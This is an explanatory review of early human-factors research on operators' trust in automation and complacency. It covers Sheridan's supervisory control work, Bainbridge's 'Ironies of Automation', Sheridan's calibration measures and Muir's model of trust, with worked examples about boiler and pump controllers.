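# Early research on operator trust in automation and complacency

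## Operators who supervise automatic machines

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers and psychologists came to use the phrase "trust in automation" for a person's expectation that an automatic machine will do its job. The topic belongs to human factors, the study of the fit between people and their equipment. Research began with plant controllers, pilots and others whose work had changed from running a process by hand to watching a computer run it. Researchers wanted to know whether these operators trusted their machines as much as was warranted, and what happened when they trusted them too much or too little. A related topic is complacency, in which operators check a machine less than they should because they assume it is working.

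Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took part in this change and wrote its history. His *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year periods. During the Second World War, engineers found that crews often could not read their machines' dials or fit into the space provided, and psychologists helped correct the displays and controls. From 1955 to 1970, researchers borrowed the mathematics of control engineering to write equations for a person steering an aircraft or a car. By Sheridan's account, the best of these predicted human responses with 95 per cent accuracy. After 1970, computers changed the work so that operators mostly watched and decided whether to intervene, and equations for how someone moves a control stick were of little help.

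Researchers call this newer kind of work supervisory control. In February 1983 nine specialists met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, with Sheridan as chair, to discuss how to study it. The US National Research Council published their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984). It defines supervisory control as all the activities of a person who directs a complex, partly automatic process through a computer. The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general orders, the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries, and the staff's abilities determine how much the supervisor has to get involved.

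In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer "closes a control loop". It repeatedly reads the state of the process through its own sensors and acts on it through valves, motors or other devices, with only general authorisation from the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense, which includes computers that only condense data for a display or expand a short command into many detailed actions. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. The most complex examples are power stations, chemical plants, modern aircraft and remotely operated vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had already examined supervisory control in machines that search for and recover objects under water.

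A single operator may use one computer to supervise many low-level controllers, and so cannot follow everything that happens in the system. The operator also sees and acts on the process only through the computer, and must therefore take a good deal on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy note that an operator may not even know whether the computer is correcting its actions against the real process or running a fixed sequence.

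### Five functions in a power station

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions that form a cycle: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In a nuclear power station, for example, the crew plans before a start-up, deciding what to leave to automatic control and when to shut down. They then instruct the computer by programming it and entering set points, which are the values, such as a water level, that an automatic controller has to hold. While the station runs, they monitor whether the automatic operation is satisfactory and adjust a set point where it is not.

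When something goes wrong, operators intervene. For the most extreme faults in a nuclear reactor, an electronic trigger responds first, inserting boron rods and injecting coolant at high pressure. The operators must still take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Afterwards they learn from what happened so they can plan better next time.

These functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat at short intervals, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons from experience take longest to reach the planning stage. Monitoring is also the only function that Sheridan and Hennessy mark as relevant in every plant condition, from start-up through normal running and faults to maintenance. The boundaries between the functions are a matter of convenience. In *Automation*, an undated statement,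 Sheridan lists six because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening.

In 1984, the argument for keeping a person in the loop was that human supervisors handled unusual situations far better than any computer-based control system, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such cases. Designers therefore automated the routine work and left the exceptions to the operator.

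Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, objected that this arrangement leaves people with two tasks they are ill suited to, watching a machine that rarely fails and taking over when it does. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators must use them when the process is behaving abnormally and needs a better operator than usual. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based her argument on earlier studies and her knowledge of industrial plants rather than a new experiment. She had first presented the paper at a conference in September 1982.

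### When to check and when to take over

Research on operators and their machines often returns to the question of how often an operator should check what the machine is doing. Sheridan devoted a paper to it as early as 1970. Each check takes time from other work, but skipping one may let a fault grow. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, the controller adds water and the level looks normal, so the operator doesn't discover the problem until the tank is leaking faster than the controller can replace the water.

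Operators should not necessarily check all the time. Bainbridge cites a study that A. R. Ephrath reported in 1980, in which the whole system performed worse with a computer aid than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

The other decision is when to switch the automation off and do the job by hand. Human-factors researchers call the division of tasks between person and machine "allocation of function." Designers settle much of it in advance, but in studies of trust the term mostly refers to the operator's choice between automatic and manual mode. The better mode depends on the task. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, which Bainbridge also reviews, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

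Operators do not necessarily rely more on automation when they are busier. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that the men in his study let the computer carry most of the responsibility for assigning tasks under light loads, but overrode it much more often under heavy loads. Bainbridge took this as a sign that the operator's view of what the computer can do matters a great deal. Sheridan and Hennessy likewise linked both checking the system and taking over from it to how trustworthy the operator believes it is.

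But an operator may also take over for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the machine. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge told the story to make a point about skill. Operators who keep their skill know that they can take over if they have to, but a job reduced to monitoring gives them little chance to keep it. Such a job is also boring and lowers their standing among their fellow workers. An observer who saw only a record of the switch to manual might have concluded instead that the night crew distrusted the controller.

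### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers came to distinguish an operator's trust in a machine from the operator's reliance on it. Trust is the expectation that the machine will do its job, and researchers usually measure it by asking operators for a rating. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, meaning whether they use, check or override the automation. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the machine deserves the operator's trust.

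A machine's trustworthiness, an operator's trust in it and her reliance on it can all differ in a single case. Suppose an automatic controller has kept a boiler's water at the correct level on 99 of the last 100 shifts. The operator on duty tonight worked the one bad shift, and when a researcher asks her to rate her trust in the controller from 0 to 10, she answers 3. Then several alarms go off elsewhere in the plant. She has no time to regulate the water herself, so she leaves the controller in automatic until morning and never checks it. She relies completely on a highly trustworthy controller that she trusts little.

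In their research review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance and argue that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Operators who trust a machine may still not use it because they lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Reliance also depends on their workload and their confidence in their own ability.

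Not everyone keeps to this usage. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, complains that people often confuse a machine's measurable trustworthiness with its user's trust, and that some papers treat trustworthiness as only the user's opinion. Yet his own definition of trust in the same article accepts use of the automation as one measure of it, which is reliance in Lee and See's scheme. Experiments may therefore report either a rating or the minutes spent in automatic mode as "trust", and one can be high while the other is low, as the operator with the boiler shows.

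Calibration is how well an operator's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness. The boiler operator's trust is badly calibrated because she gives a low rating to a machine that almost always works. She was probably still right to leave it in automatic.

### The main works from 1975 to 1997

Lee and See trace the early argument to a 1975 paper by Sheridan and to the 1984 report. In both, Sheridan proposed that trust might mediate the relationship between people and automation as it does between one person and another. Lee and See also list an earlier laboratory study, published by Halprin, Johnson and Thornburry in 1973. Sheridan and Verplank's undersea report followed in 1978. In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry published a paper on the promises and problems of flight-deck automation. Bainbridge drew on it for her 1982 conference paper and the version printed in 1983. Curry and the psychologist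 Neville Moray, then at the University of Toronto, were among the nine specialists at Sarasota.

Moray links that meeting to the experiments. Bonnie Muir published a paper on trust and its calibration in 1987 and completed a thesis with experiments in 1989. The journal versions came out only in 1994 and 1996, the second co-authored by Moray, so results from the 1980s often carry mid-1990s dates. Moray had meanwhile moved to the University of Illinois, where he chaired the doctoral committee of John Lee, later the first author of the 2004 review. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) starts from the fact that operators were no longer active controllers, a change that had also occupied Sheridan. Lee and Moray published joint papers in 1992 and 1994.

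In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and introduced two terms that later authors apply freely to earlier work. "Misuse" means relying on automation too much, and "disuse" means neglecting or underusing it. Researchers in the 1980s had already described these problems, but they wrote about trust, distrust and complacency. A present-day author might well classify Bainbridge's night shift as disuse.

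## Sheridan's case for treating trust as a measurable variable

Sheridan and Hennessy give trust less than two pages of their report on the Sarasota workshop, though their summary lists it among the main concepts of supervisory control. Others contributed to the 1984 passage, although the idea is usually credited to Sheridan. Each of the nine specialists wrote a short paper before the workshop, and the editors merged those papers with the discussion.

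### Acting on perceived trustworthiness

Sheridan and Hennessy argue that an operator who gives a command to an automatic controller needs some sign that the controller will carry it out, especially in an emergency. Without one, the operator may spend a lot of time checking the low-level equipment, even if nothing is wrong with it. The two researchers conclude that behaviour depends on how trustworthy the operator perceives the machine to be, regardless of how trustworthy it actually is. Operators could therefore treat two identical controllers quite differently if only one had a display confirming that a valve had closed.

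Beyond some point, they continue, the operator will prefer to do the job by hand and will be more efficient that way. This can happen even when the machine is sound. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, and handing it to the computer takes two. An operator who then spends nine minutes checking the computer's work has used eleven minutes, one more than the job takes by hand. A colleague who checks for one minute needs only three. The first operator is wrong to distrust the computer, but given that distrust, working by hand is sensible.

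Sheridan and Hennessy cite no experiment for this part of the argument. They treat perceived and actual trustworthiness as connected, and expect an operator's trust to become more appropriate over time as long as the system gives reasonable feedback. If it does not, they recommend making some aspects of its performance easier to see.

They also conclude that misplaced trust is a source of human error. Slips and forgetting are common in any kind of work, but a system can also fail because its operator exercises control too often or too seldom, which they attribute to mistrusting the system or trusting it too much. The practical aim was thus to make operators' trust accurate.

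### Predictability and desirability

Sheridan and Hennessy give trust two dimensions: how predictable the consequences of an action are, and how desirable they are. A pump that always cuts out at a certain pressure behaves undesirably, but an operator who knows about it can keep the pressure down or have a second pump ready. A pump that cuts out at random is harder to cope with, even if it cuts out no more often. As they put it, when trouble cannot be avoided, "one would at least like to be able to predict it."

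The distinction matters for measurement because the two dimensions call for different kinds of evidence. A record of past performance can show how predictable a pump is. Whether its behaviour is desirable also depends on what the operator is trying to achieve, and on how much a delay matters compared with, say, a damaged motor. Sheridan returns to this difficulty in his history of man-machine systems, which treats 1985 as the present. Economists had developed the idea of utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and designers of computer advisers needed some such measure to rank options. But psychologists who studied decisions had recently cast doubt on the classical theory of utility. Sheridan suggests that deciding what is good may eventually be the only role left to the human supervisor.

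Operators also have to judge more than one thing about a machine. Sheridan and Hennessy give examples of what they might ask, such as whether an emergency subsystem will work if put to the test, whether they can push the system a bit further, and what will happen if maintenance is delayed. These questions all concern the system's performance, but operators also ask whether they can trust the warning indicators that report its condition. An operator may trust a pump far more than its gauge, and a single question about trust in "the system" would not capture that difference.

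In their 1984 report, Sheridan and Hennessy suggest that trust, at its simplest, has to do with "statistical confidence" in what part of a system will do and what will follow. They say only that this is part of trust, which may have many ingredients.

### What a measure would be for

The main argument for treating trust as a variable is that, if perceived trustworthiness drives behaviour, measuring an operator's trust could help predict that operator's performance. The workshop's example of a measure is whether an operator diagnoses situations as emergencies. This measures what the operator concludes from the evidence, and is quite unlike the rating scales that Muir later introduced.

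The example's weakness is that trust is only one of the things that affect such a diagnosis. An operator who declares many emergencies may distrust the automatic protection, be cautious by temperament, or have faced more real emergencies than usual that month. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to give several operators the same events and obtain other evidence of their trust.

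Measuring trust could also reveal a systematic bias. If a whole crew consistently expected too little of an emergency subsystem, the problem would probably not be one nervous individual. Sheridan and Hennessy propose fixing this with either better diagnostics in the system or training for the operator. Both remedies presuppose that someone has compared the operators' trust with the system's actual performance.

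Many engineers of the time would have been suspicious of treating trust as a measurable variable. Sheridan writes in his history that engineers are uncomfortable with subjectivity. Psychologists had been just as wary. Not many years earlier, respectable psychologists would not accept even "thinking" as a scientific topic, because they saw no direct and repeatable way to measure it. The computer changed that, and by the mid-1980s researchers would accept what people said aloud during an experiment as evidence if it correlated with the behaviour of a computational model. Sheridan had some reservations about this standard and thought the line between metaphor and proof had become less clear. Trust in machines was open to the same complaint, since the idea began as an analogy with trust between people.

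Engineers had mathematics for comparing a belief with the truth. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, Sheridan (1984) separates how certain someone is from whether that person is right. He measures knowledge in bits, by how far an expectation narrows the possibilities. Someone who is sure which of four equally likely states is true has two bits of knowledge by this measure, even if he is wrong. Sheridan therefore needed a second quantity, calibration, which compares the expectations in one model of the world with the truth, or with the expectations in another person's or computer's model.

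One of his formulas for it is the relative entropy,

C = Σ q log(q/p),

where p is the probability that the person gives to a state, q is its true probability, and the sum runs over all the possible states. C is zero when every p equals its q and grows as they diverge, so Sheridan remarks that it really measures miscalibration. He also offers a version based on the chi-square statistic and mentions simpler alternatives such as a correlation.

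Sheridan defined calibration for knowledge in general, but the definition could also apply to an operator's expectations. If a boiler controller holds the water level on 99 shifts out of 100 and the operator expects it to succeed on only 70, C is about 0.45 bits, using base-2 logarithms. If the controller instead succeeds on 70 shifts and the operator expects 99, the gap is the same size, but C rises to about 1.12 bits because the operator expected failure on only 1 shift in 100 and it happens on 30.

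If the operator gives failure a probability of exactly zero, C becomes infinite. Sheridan thought this made sense. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. An operator who followed the rule strictly and had ruled out a fault would keep ruling it out whatever the instruments showed.

The formula requires probabilities, though, and a trust rating is not a probability. An operator who rates her trust in a controller at 3 out of 10 may mean that a failure would be very serious, or that she does not understand how the controller works, rather than that she expects it to fail on seven shifts in ten. The mathematics of calibration was available in 1984, but researchers had to decide what numbers should represent trust before they could apply it.

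### Transparency and the novice operator

Sheridan and Hennessy call a system transparent when users can "see through" its displays to its workings and form a correct picture of the task. They warn that greater transparency will not necessarily produce greater trust. Transparency can still serve the aim of accurate trust, since an operator who sees clearly how a poor machine works ought to trust it less.

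Operators can also use only a limited amount of detail. Someone who cannot follow hundreds of separate readings needs a summary from the computer, and must then trust the summary as well as the machinery behind it. Sheridan and Hennessy think the best solution is probably to provide alternative displays and controls. Some would give the operator fairly direct contact with the details of the task, while others would work through a computer acting as "an honest and trustworthy broker." An operator who doubted the broker could then look at the details.

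Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, and considered this usually appropriate, at least in part, because novices are unreliable themselves. But they knew of contrary evidence from W. T. Wood's 1982 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studied how people use machine aids when handling several changing tasks. Wood compared people's behaviour with a mathematical model of the best possible choices. Sheridan and Hennessy report that relatively inexperienced operators could either do a task themselves or give it to a computer algorithm, and that some chose the computer even though readily available evidence showed they could do the task better and faster without it.

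Sheridan and Hennessy mention Wood's finding as conflicting evidence directly after their warning about transparency, but it seems more relevant to what they say about novices. It shows that a beginner may rely on a machine too much from the start. It also casts doubt on the hope that feedback will correct trust, because Wood's operators had the relevant evidence available and some still chose the worse option.

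Their choice of the algorithm does not by itself show that they trusted it, either. They may have underrated their own skill or wanted to avoid the effort. Asking them to rate the algorithm and their own ability separately could have helped distinguish these explanations. John Lee later considered operators' self-confidence alongside trust, largely for this reason.

### From the undersea report to the list of 1988

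Sheridan's interest in trust came from his work on remotely operated machines, such as the undersea equipment that he and Verplank wrote about in 1978. They examined how a human and a computer share control, which requires trust, among other things.

Sheridan then took up the wider effects of automation. In a 1983 paper, he, Vamos and Aida asked how to adapt automation to people, culture and society. Martin and colleagues later referred to it in their own paper on the subject, and observed that engineers who develop abstract models tend not to be concerned mainly with the social consequences. The question Sheridan and his co-authors raised was much broader than whether one operator trusts one controller, and harder to measure.

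In 1988 Sheridan returned to trust in a conference paper on military command and control systems, this time dividing it into seven attributes. He repeated and explained the list in 2019. The table below summarizes his explanations and illustrates each attribute with a boiler controller.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | The automation makes few errors | The controller holds the water level on 99 shifts out of 100 |
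| Usefulness | It does what is most important, for example in trading benefits against costs | It regulates the water, which the operator has no time to do |
| Robustness | It can perform variations of the task | It still holds the level when demand for steam suddenly rises |
| Understandability | The user can see how and why it is doing what it does | A display gives the reading that caused a valve to open |
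| Explication of intent | The user can see what it will do next | The same display gives the next valve movement |
| Familiarity | The user knows it from past experience | The operator has worked with this controller for years |
| Dependence | The user depends on it, compared with other ways of doing the task | The only alternative is to regulate the water by hand |

The two dimensions of 1984 are still recognisable in the list. Reliability, understandability and knowledge of the machine's intent all help an operator predict what will happen, and usefulness is close to desirability. The longer list gives a designer more specific properties to work on. An operator who complains that she cannot trust a controller may need a machine that fails less often, or may only need to see what it will do next.

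In 2019 Sheridan sorted the seven attributes into two groups. He treated the first five as properties of the automation that make it trustworthy, and the other two, familiarity and dependence, as attributes of the user's trust. Dependence fits the second group poorly, because a user can trust a machine little and still depend on it heavily when the alternatives are worse.

Sheridan calls all seven attributes "objective" because they are "conceivably measurable by objective means." Reliability can be measured by counting errors, but it is less clear how to measure understandability, which varies from person to person. He does not give a unit for each attribute or a rule for adding them up, and he holds that their importance depends entirely on the context. For the mechanism that automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor, statistical reliability is critical and nearly everything else is irrelevant.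 But a buyer may return a coffee maker that works perfectly because she cannot understand the instructions.

### Sheridan's later account of trust

Sheridan's 2019 article is partly an attempt to reconcile his list with the terms that other researchers had since adopted. He compares it with the six attributes in Muir and Moray's work (reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility) and argues that the two sets mostly agree. Some of his pairings are plausible, such as predictability with understandability, since a user who knows how a machine works can often tell what it will do. Others are rather loose. He treats dependability as much the same as usefulness, yet a machine that breaks down every week may still be very useful when it runs. Sheridan concedes that one can always argue that the terms do not quite correspond.

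His definition of trust had also changed by 2019, when he described it as a person's propensity to submit to vulnerability and unpredictability and use the automation nevertheless. In the 1984 report, predictability was one of the dimensions of trust, which seems to imply that people would trust a more predictable machine more. The two definitions are compatible if the earlier one describes what builds trust and the later one describes when a person needs it, but they suggest different experiments. A researcher who follows the 1984 report might vary how regularly a machine fails, while one who follows the later definition would have to make sure that the participants had something to lose.

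Sheridan's other reason for returning to the subject was artificial intelligence. He expected trust in automation to become more like trust in another person as the automation became more "intelligent", so he added six attributes from the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He defined loyalty, for instance, as the degree to which a computer remembers and adapts to a user's way of working. He also proposed that the computer might keep a record of how far it could trust the user. For example, a car's fuel warning could come on earlier for a driver who repeatedly lets the tank run almost dry. Sheridan and Hennessy made a related point in the 1984 report: designers also decide how far to trust the operator, and build displays, controls and procedures accordingly.

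Sheridan described the 2019 article as a concept paper without empirical data. The research he still wanted to see included a study asking people to rank or weight the attributes he had listed three decades earlier, and to rate how similar they were in meaning. He thought that questions about "automation in general" would produce answers too varied to be useful, and recommended asking the expected users of one kind of machine, such as airline pilots or anaesthesiologists.

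### The missing scale, model and data

In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy called for research into the appropriate criteria for trusting a system, so that someone could develop a theory of trust. They did not claim to have one themselves. They had a plausible sequence of steps from perceived trustworthiness to checking and taking over, but no model of how experience with a machine raises or lowers trust, or of how much trust an operator needs before leaving the machine alone. They also had no rating scale, and the only experiment they cite in the passage is Wood's thesis.

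The data would be hard to collect. Sheridan and Hennessy thought that real systems were the best place to study operators' trust in control mechanisms, but serious faults in real systems are rare, and researchers often have to rely on what operators say about them afterwards. In a simulator, a researcher can produce a fault on demand and record every action that follows. However, the participants must be experienced operators or people trained to an equivalent level, and this training can take hundreds of hours for a realistic copy of a large industrial plant. Even in fairly simple tasks, some operators emphasise speed and others accuracy, and a researcher could easily mistake this difference in style for a difference in trust.

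A cheaper option was a simplified simulation, which Sheridan and Hennessy considered most suitable for connecting basic psychological data with qualitative models. Muir built her rating scales around one, a simulated milk plant. The 1984 report contains a caution that principles found in simple settings may eventually need testing in a full-scale simulation or a real plant, where the operator's goals may differ from the designer's.

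## Muir's model of trust in a machine

Sheridan and Hennessy had asked for a theory of trust, and Bonnie Muir built one from research on trust between people, first in her 1987 paper and then more fully in her 1994 article. She drew mainly on two works. She took a list of things an operator may expect of a machine from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 had sorted out what people expect of each other when they trust. She took a list of the grounds an operator may have for those expectations from the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who in 1985 had described how trust changes as a close relationship matures.

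### What people expect of each other

The broadest expectation Barber describes is persistence. People assume that physical laws will hold tomorrow, that human life will go on, and that others will mostly keep behaving decently. Few people think about these assumptions, but planning a shift at a power station depends on them.

Barber's other two expectations concern a particular person or role. The first is technical competence. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), a University of Tsukuba doctoral thesis that repeats Muir's later experiments, gives the example of patients who expect a doctor to perform an operation well. The second is fiduciary responsibility, a term from the law of trustees, who look after someone else's money. Patients also expect the doctor to recommend an operation only if they need one. In a passage that Lee and See quote,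 Barber describes this as a duty to show "a special concern for other's interests above their own".

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) explains fiduciary obligation as what people are forced to rely on when they cannot evaluate the other party's competence. Patients, for example, usually cannot judge the surgery themselves, so they have to count on the doctor's sense of duty. An operator who sees a process only through a computer is in a similar position.

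Barber divided competence into expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance. Muir matched these to the knowledge-based, rule-based and skill-based levels of human behaviour that Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983. For example, a pump controller may be competent at holding a steady flow (skill) and at slowing the pump when the motor passes a temperature limit (rule), but useless in a fault that its designers didn't foresee (knowledge).

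### How the grounds for trust change

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna thought that trust between partners begins with predictability. One partner notices that the other behaves consistently, for instance by arriving on time, and comes to expect that behaviour to continue. This works best when circumstances are stable, because behaviour may change when they do.

Over time, people shift their attention from a partner's actions to the partner's character. A partner who has kept promises when it was inconvenient seems dependable, and the other partner can learn this only by taking some risk. A partner who has never had a reason to break a promise has given much weaker evidence of dependability.

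Faith covers situations that have not yet come up. Someone's record of punctuality, for example, cannot establish how they will respond to a partner's serious illness. Rempel and colleagues describe faith as an emotional security that lets people "go beyond the available evidence". In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) point out that predictability and dependability refer to past experience, while faith generalises to the future. They also describe the model as hierarchical, moving from specific acts to qualities of the person and then to convictions about what will happen.

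The psychologists' vocabulary differs greatly from that of control engineering, but both fields use subjective probability. Lee and See quote a definition from the 1985 paper that relates trust to the subjective probability a person gives to future events. Sheridan had used such probabilities a year earlier to measure how well a person's expectations match the truth.

### Trust as a set of expectations

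Muir's 1994 definition treats trust as a composite of Barber's expectations. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, summarise it as

Tᵢⱼ = Eᵢ(Pₙ,ₘ) + Eᵢ(TCPⱼ) + Eᵢ(FRⱼ).

Here i is the person who trusts, and j is the person or machine that i trusts. T is trust, and Eᵢ is an expectation that i holds. P is the persistence of the natural order (n) and of the moral social order (m). TCP is technically competent performance, and FR is fiduciary responsibility, which includes notions of intent, power and authority. Muir calls i and j members of a system, so the same formula can describe an operator's trust in a pump controller or in a colleague.

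The persistence term has no subscript j, so it is the same for every machine. An operator expects the laws of physics to hold for every pump, so persistence cannot explain why she trusts one pump more than another. In an experiment that compares machines, any difference in trust has to come from competence or responsibility.

Muir adds that trust is related to objective measures of these properties but "not necessarily isomorphic with" them. An operator may expect more or less competence than the machine has, so her advice on calibration includes finding out which of the operator's expectations is wrong.

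The formula adds the expectations together, which is a strong assumption because a high rating on one can then make up for a low rating on another. Suppose an operator rates two controllers from 0 to 10. She gives the first 9 for competence and 1 for responsibility, and gives the second 5 for each. Both total 10, so under the formula she should trust them equally if persistence is the same. But she might well refuse to leave the first controller unsupervised because she rates its responsibility so low. Multiplying the ratings would reflect this better, since the first controller would score 9 and the second 25.

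Muir allowed for this. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reproduce a longer, hypothetical version of her model, in which P, TCP and FR stand for the person's expectations:

T = B₀ + B₁P + B₂TCP + B₃FR + B₄(P × TCP) + B₅(P × FR) + B₆(TCP × FR) + B₇(P × TCP × FR).

B₀ is the starting level, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ give each expectation its own weight. The remaining numbers set how much the expectations matter in combination. If B₆ is positive, for example, an extra point of responsibility raises trust more for a highly competent machine than for a less competent one. Muir did not supply values for the eight numbers. A researcher would have to estimate them from operators' ratings, and they could differ between kinds of work.

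Trust also differs from confidence, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues treat as a qualifier that a person attaches to a particular estimate. An operator may be sure that a worn pump will stop before midnight without trusting the pump. In Muir's definition, the expectation of competence serves the same purpose as desirability did for Sheridan and Hennessy, since the operator must expect the pump to perform well, not merely as she predicts.

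### Crossing the two theories

Muir combined the two theories in a table, with Barber's expectations as the rows and the grounds from Rempel and colleagues as the columns. The version below paraphrases her entries on persistence. Its rows for competence and responsibility instead use the example of a controller that keeps a pump's flow at the operator's set point and slows the pump when its motor gets too hot.

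| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of physical nature | Things have happened as physics says they should | The physical world is orderly | The same physics will apply tomorrow |
| Persistence of human life | People have stayed alive so far | Staying alive follows a regular pattern | People will go on living |
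| Persistence of the social order | People and computers have behaved decently | Decency is part of their character | Their decency will last |
| Technical competence of the pump controller | When the operator raises the set point, the flow rises to match it, as it did before | The controller is a sound one that keeps the flow right even when the supply pressure varies | It will also cope with conditions that the operator has never seen |
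| Fiduciary responsibility of the pump controller | It has slowed the pump every time the motor overheated | It generally protects the equipment, even at the cost of output | It will still take the safe course in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed |

A researcher can use the table to trace a low rating to a particular cell. An operator who gives the controller 4 out of 10 may have seen the flow drift, or may not yet have seen the controller in a power failure.

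Some cells in Muir's table apply to a machine more easily than others. In the row for competence, the entry under faith is that the machine will continue to be dependable, which doesn't involve motives. The row for responsibility is harder to interpret. Slowing an overheated pump looks responsible, but an engineer could list it as a task in the specification, and a controller that failed to do it would then be incompetent rather than irresponsible.

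### What the model predicts

One prediction is that competence should matter more than responsibility to an operator's trust in a machine. Abbass and colleagues describe trust in general with a game that helps explain why. A person who refuses to trust gains and loses nothing. If she trusts, she gains G if the other party cooperates and loses R if it defects. The other party earns Z by cooperating and W by defecting. W is larger than Z, so the other party is tempted to defect, and W − Z measures the temptation.

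With a human partner, the truster has to consider both the partner's ability and this temptation. A pump controller earns neither W nor Z and cannot be tempted. Apart from the stakes, the operator only needs to estimate its competence, which is the probability, p, that it will do the job. If she wants to come out ahead on average, she should hand over the task when pG is greater than (1 − p)R, that is, when p is greater than R/(G + R). If a failure loses nine times as much as a success gains, the controller has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

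Muir also expected the best predictor of an operator's overall trust to change with experience, from predictability at the start to dependability and eventually to faith. Operators can see after a few trials whether a machine behaves consistently. They need longer to judge its general character, and longer still before they will count on it in new conditions.

This is a prediction about what trust depends on, and not about how high it is. An operator might rate her trust at 7 out of 10 in both her first and her tenth week. In the first week, however, her rating should follow her opinion of the machine's predictability, while by the tenth it should follow her faith in it more closely. To test this, a researcher has to ask for ratings of overall trust and of each basis at several times, and then see which basis predicts overall trust best each time. Muir and Moray set up the comparison as

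Trust = Predictability + Dependability + Faith,

and also used a longer version with competence, responsibility and reliability added. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write that the two researchers "showed" the expected order, but it was only their hypothesis, and Jieun Lee reports that their results came out in the reverse order.

There were reasons to doubt the sequence even before any experiment. People getting to know each other can usually wait for some evidence before depending on one another, but an operator may have to run a new controller on her first day because her employer has installed it. If she trusts it then, her trust may come from the manual, the instructor or the general reputation of such machines, since she has not seen how it behaves. Some of the novices in Wood's thesis had likewise relied on a computer without waiting for evidence that it was reliable.

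### A machine without motives

The general objection to Muir's borrowing is that trust in a machine differs in kind from trust in a person. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) says briefly that benevolence arguably requires intention, which purely technological systems do not have. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* makes much the same point and adds that a machine's apparent intentions may reflect its designer's biases. If this is right, the column for faith in motives and the row for fiduciary responsibility describe qualities that a pump controller cannot have.

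Abbass and colleagues go further, arguing that someone who relies on a machine that does not understand trust has only confidence in its performance. When such a machine fails, they argue, people regard its manufacturer as untrustworthy for supplying it, but not, strictly, the machine itself, because it has no free will. The researchers admit that others may prefer to call both cases different forms of trust.

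When a controller lets a pump burn out, the plant's owner may blame the manufacturer and demand compensation, but the operator still has to decide how closely to watch that controller the next day. If an identical controller beside it has worked well for years, she may watch the faulty one closely and still leave the other alone. Her opinion of the manufacturer cannot explain the difference, since the same company made both.

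It is also unclear whether operators themselves think in terms of trust. Kelly and colleagues found some evidence that air traffic controllers do not, and are more concerned with whether a system works. Their example is Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns controllers when aircraft may come too close together. It went into service in Britain in March 1996 after extensive trials, followed by regular evaluations that included detailed questionnaires. According to Kelly and colleagues, none of the reports on it contain the word "trust". The reports cover topics such as nuisance alerts, training and the display.

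But the absence of a word is weak evidence that the attitude is absent. The same review describes a survey by the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in which over 60 per cent of air traffic controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new technology, so they evidently understood the question. Kelly and colleagues also note that air traffic controllers had come to rely on the conflict alert despite its known reliability problems. To explain that reliance, a researcher would still need to know what the controllers expected the alert to do.

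Part of the objection does not apply to Muir's definition, because the definition concerns the expectations of i, the person, and people can have expectations about qualities that a machine lacks. Lee and See describe research showing that people respond socially to computers. Dominant users tend to prefer software that says "You should definitely do this", and submissive users prefer the more tentative "Perhaps you should do this". Neither program has a personality, but the wording affects how well users accept the program.

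Abbass and colleagues also review work by Jian and colleagues, who collected words that people associate with trust and distrust and asked participants to rate how close they were in meaning. The results did not differ between trust in people and trust in machines, which supports using the same vocabulary for both. However, the results do not show that the two kinds of trust grow in the same way, which Muir's prediction about predictability, dependability and faith also requires.

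Responsibility also complicates calibration. A researcher can compare an operator's expectation of competence with the machine's record, but if machines have no responsibility, the researcher has nothing to compare a responsibility rating with. An operator could then rate a controller's responsibility at 2 or at 9, and neither rating would be too high or too low.

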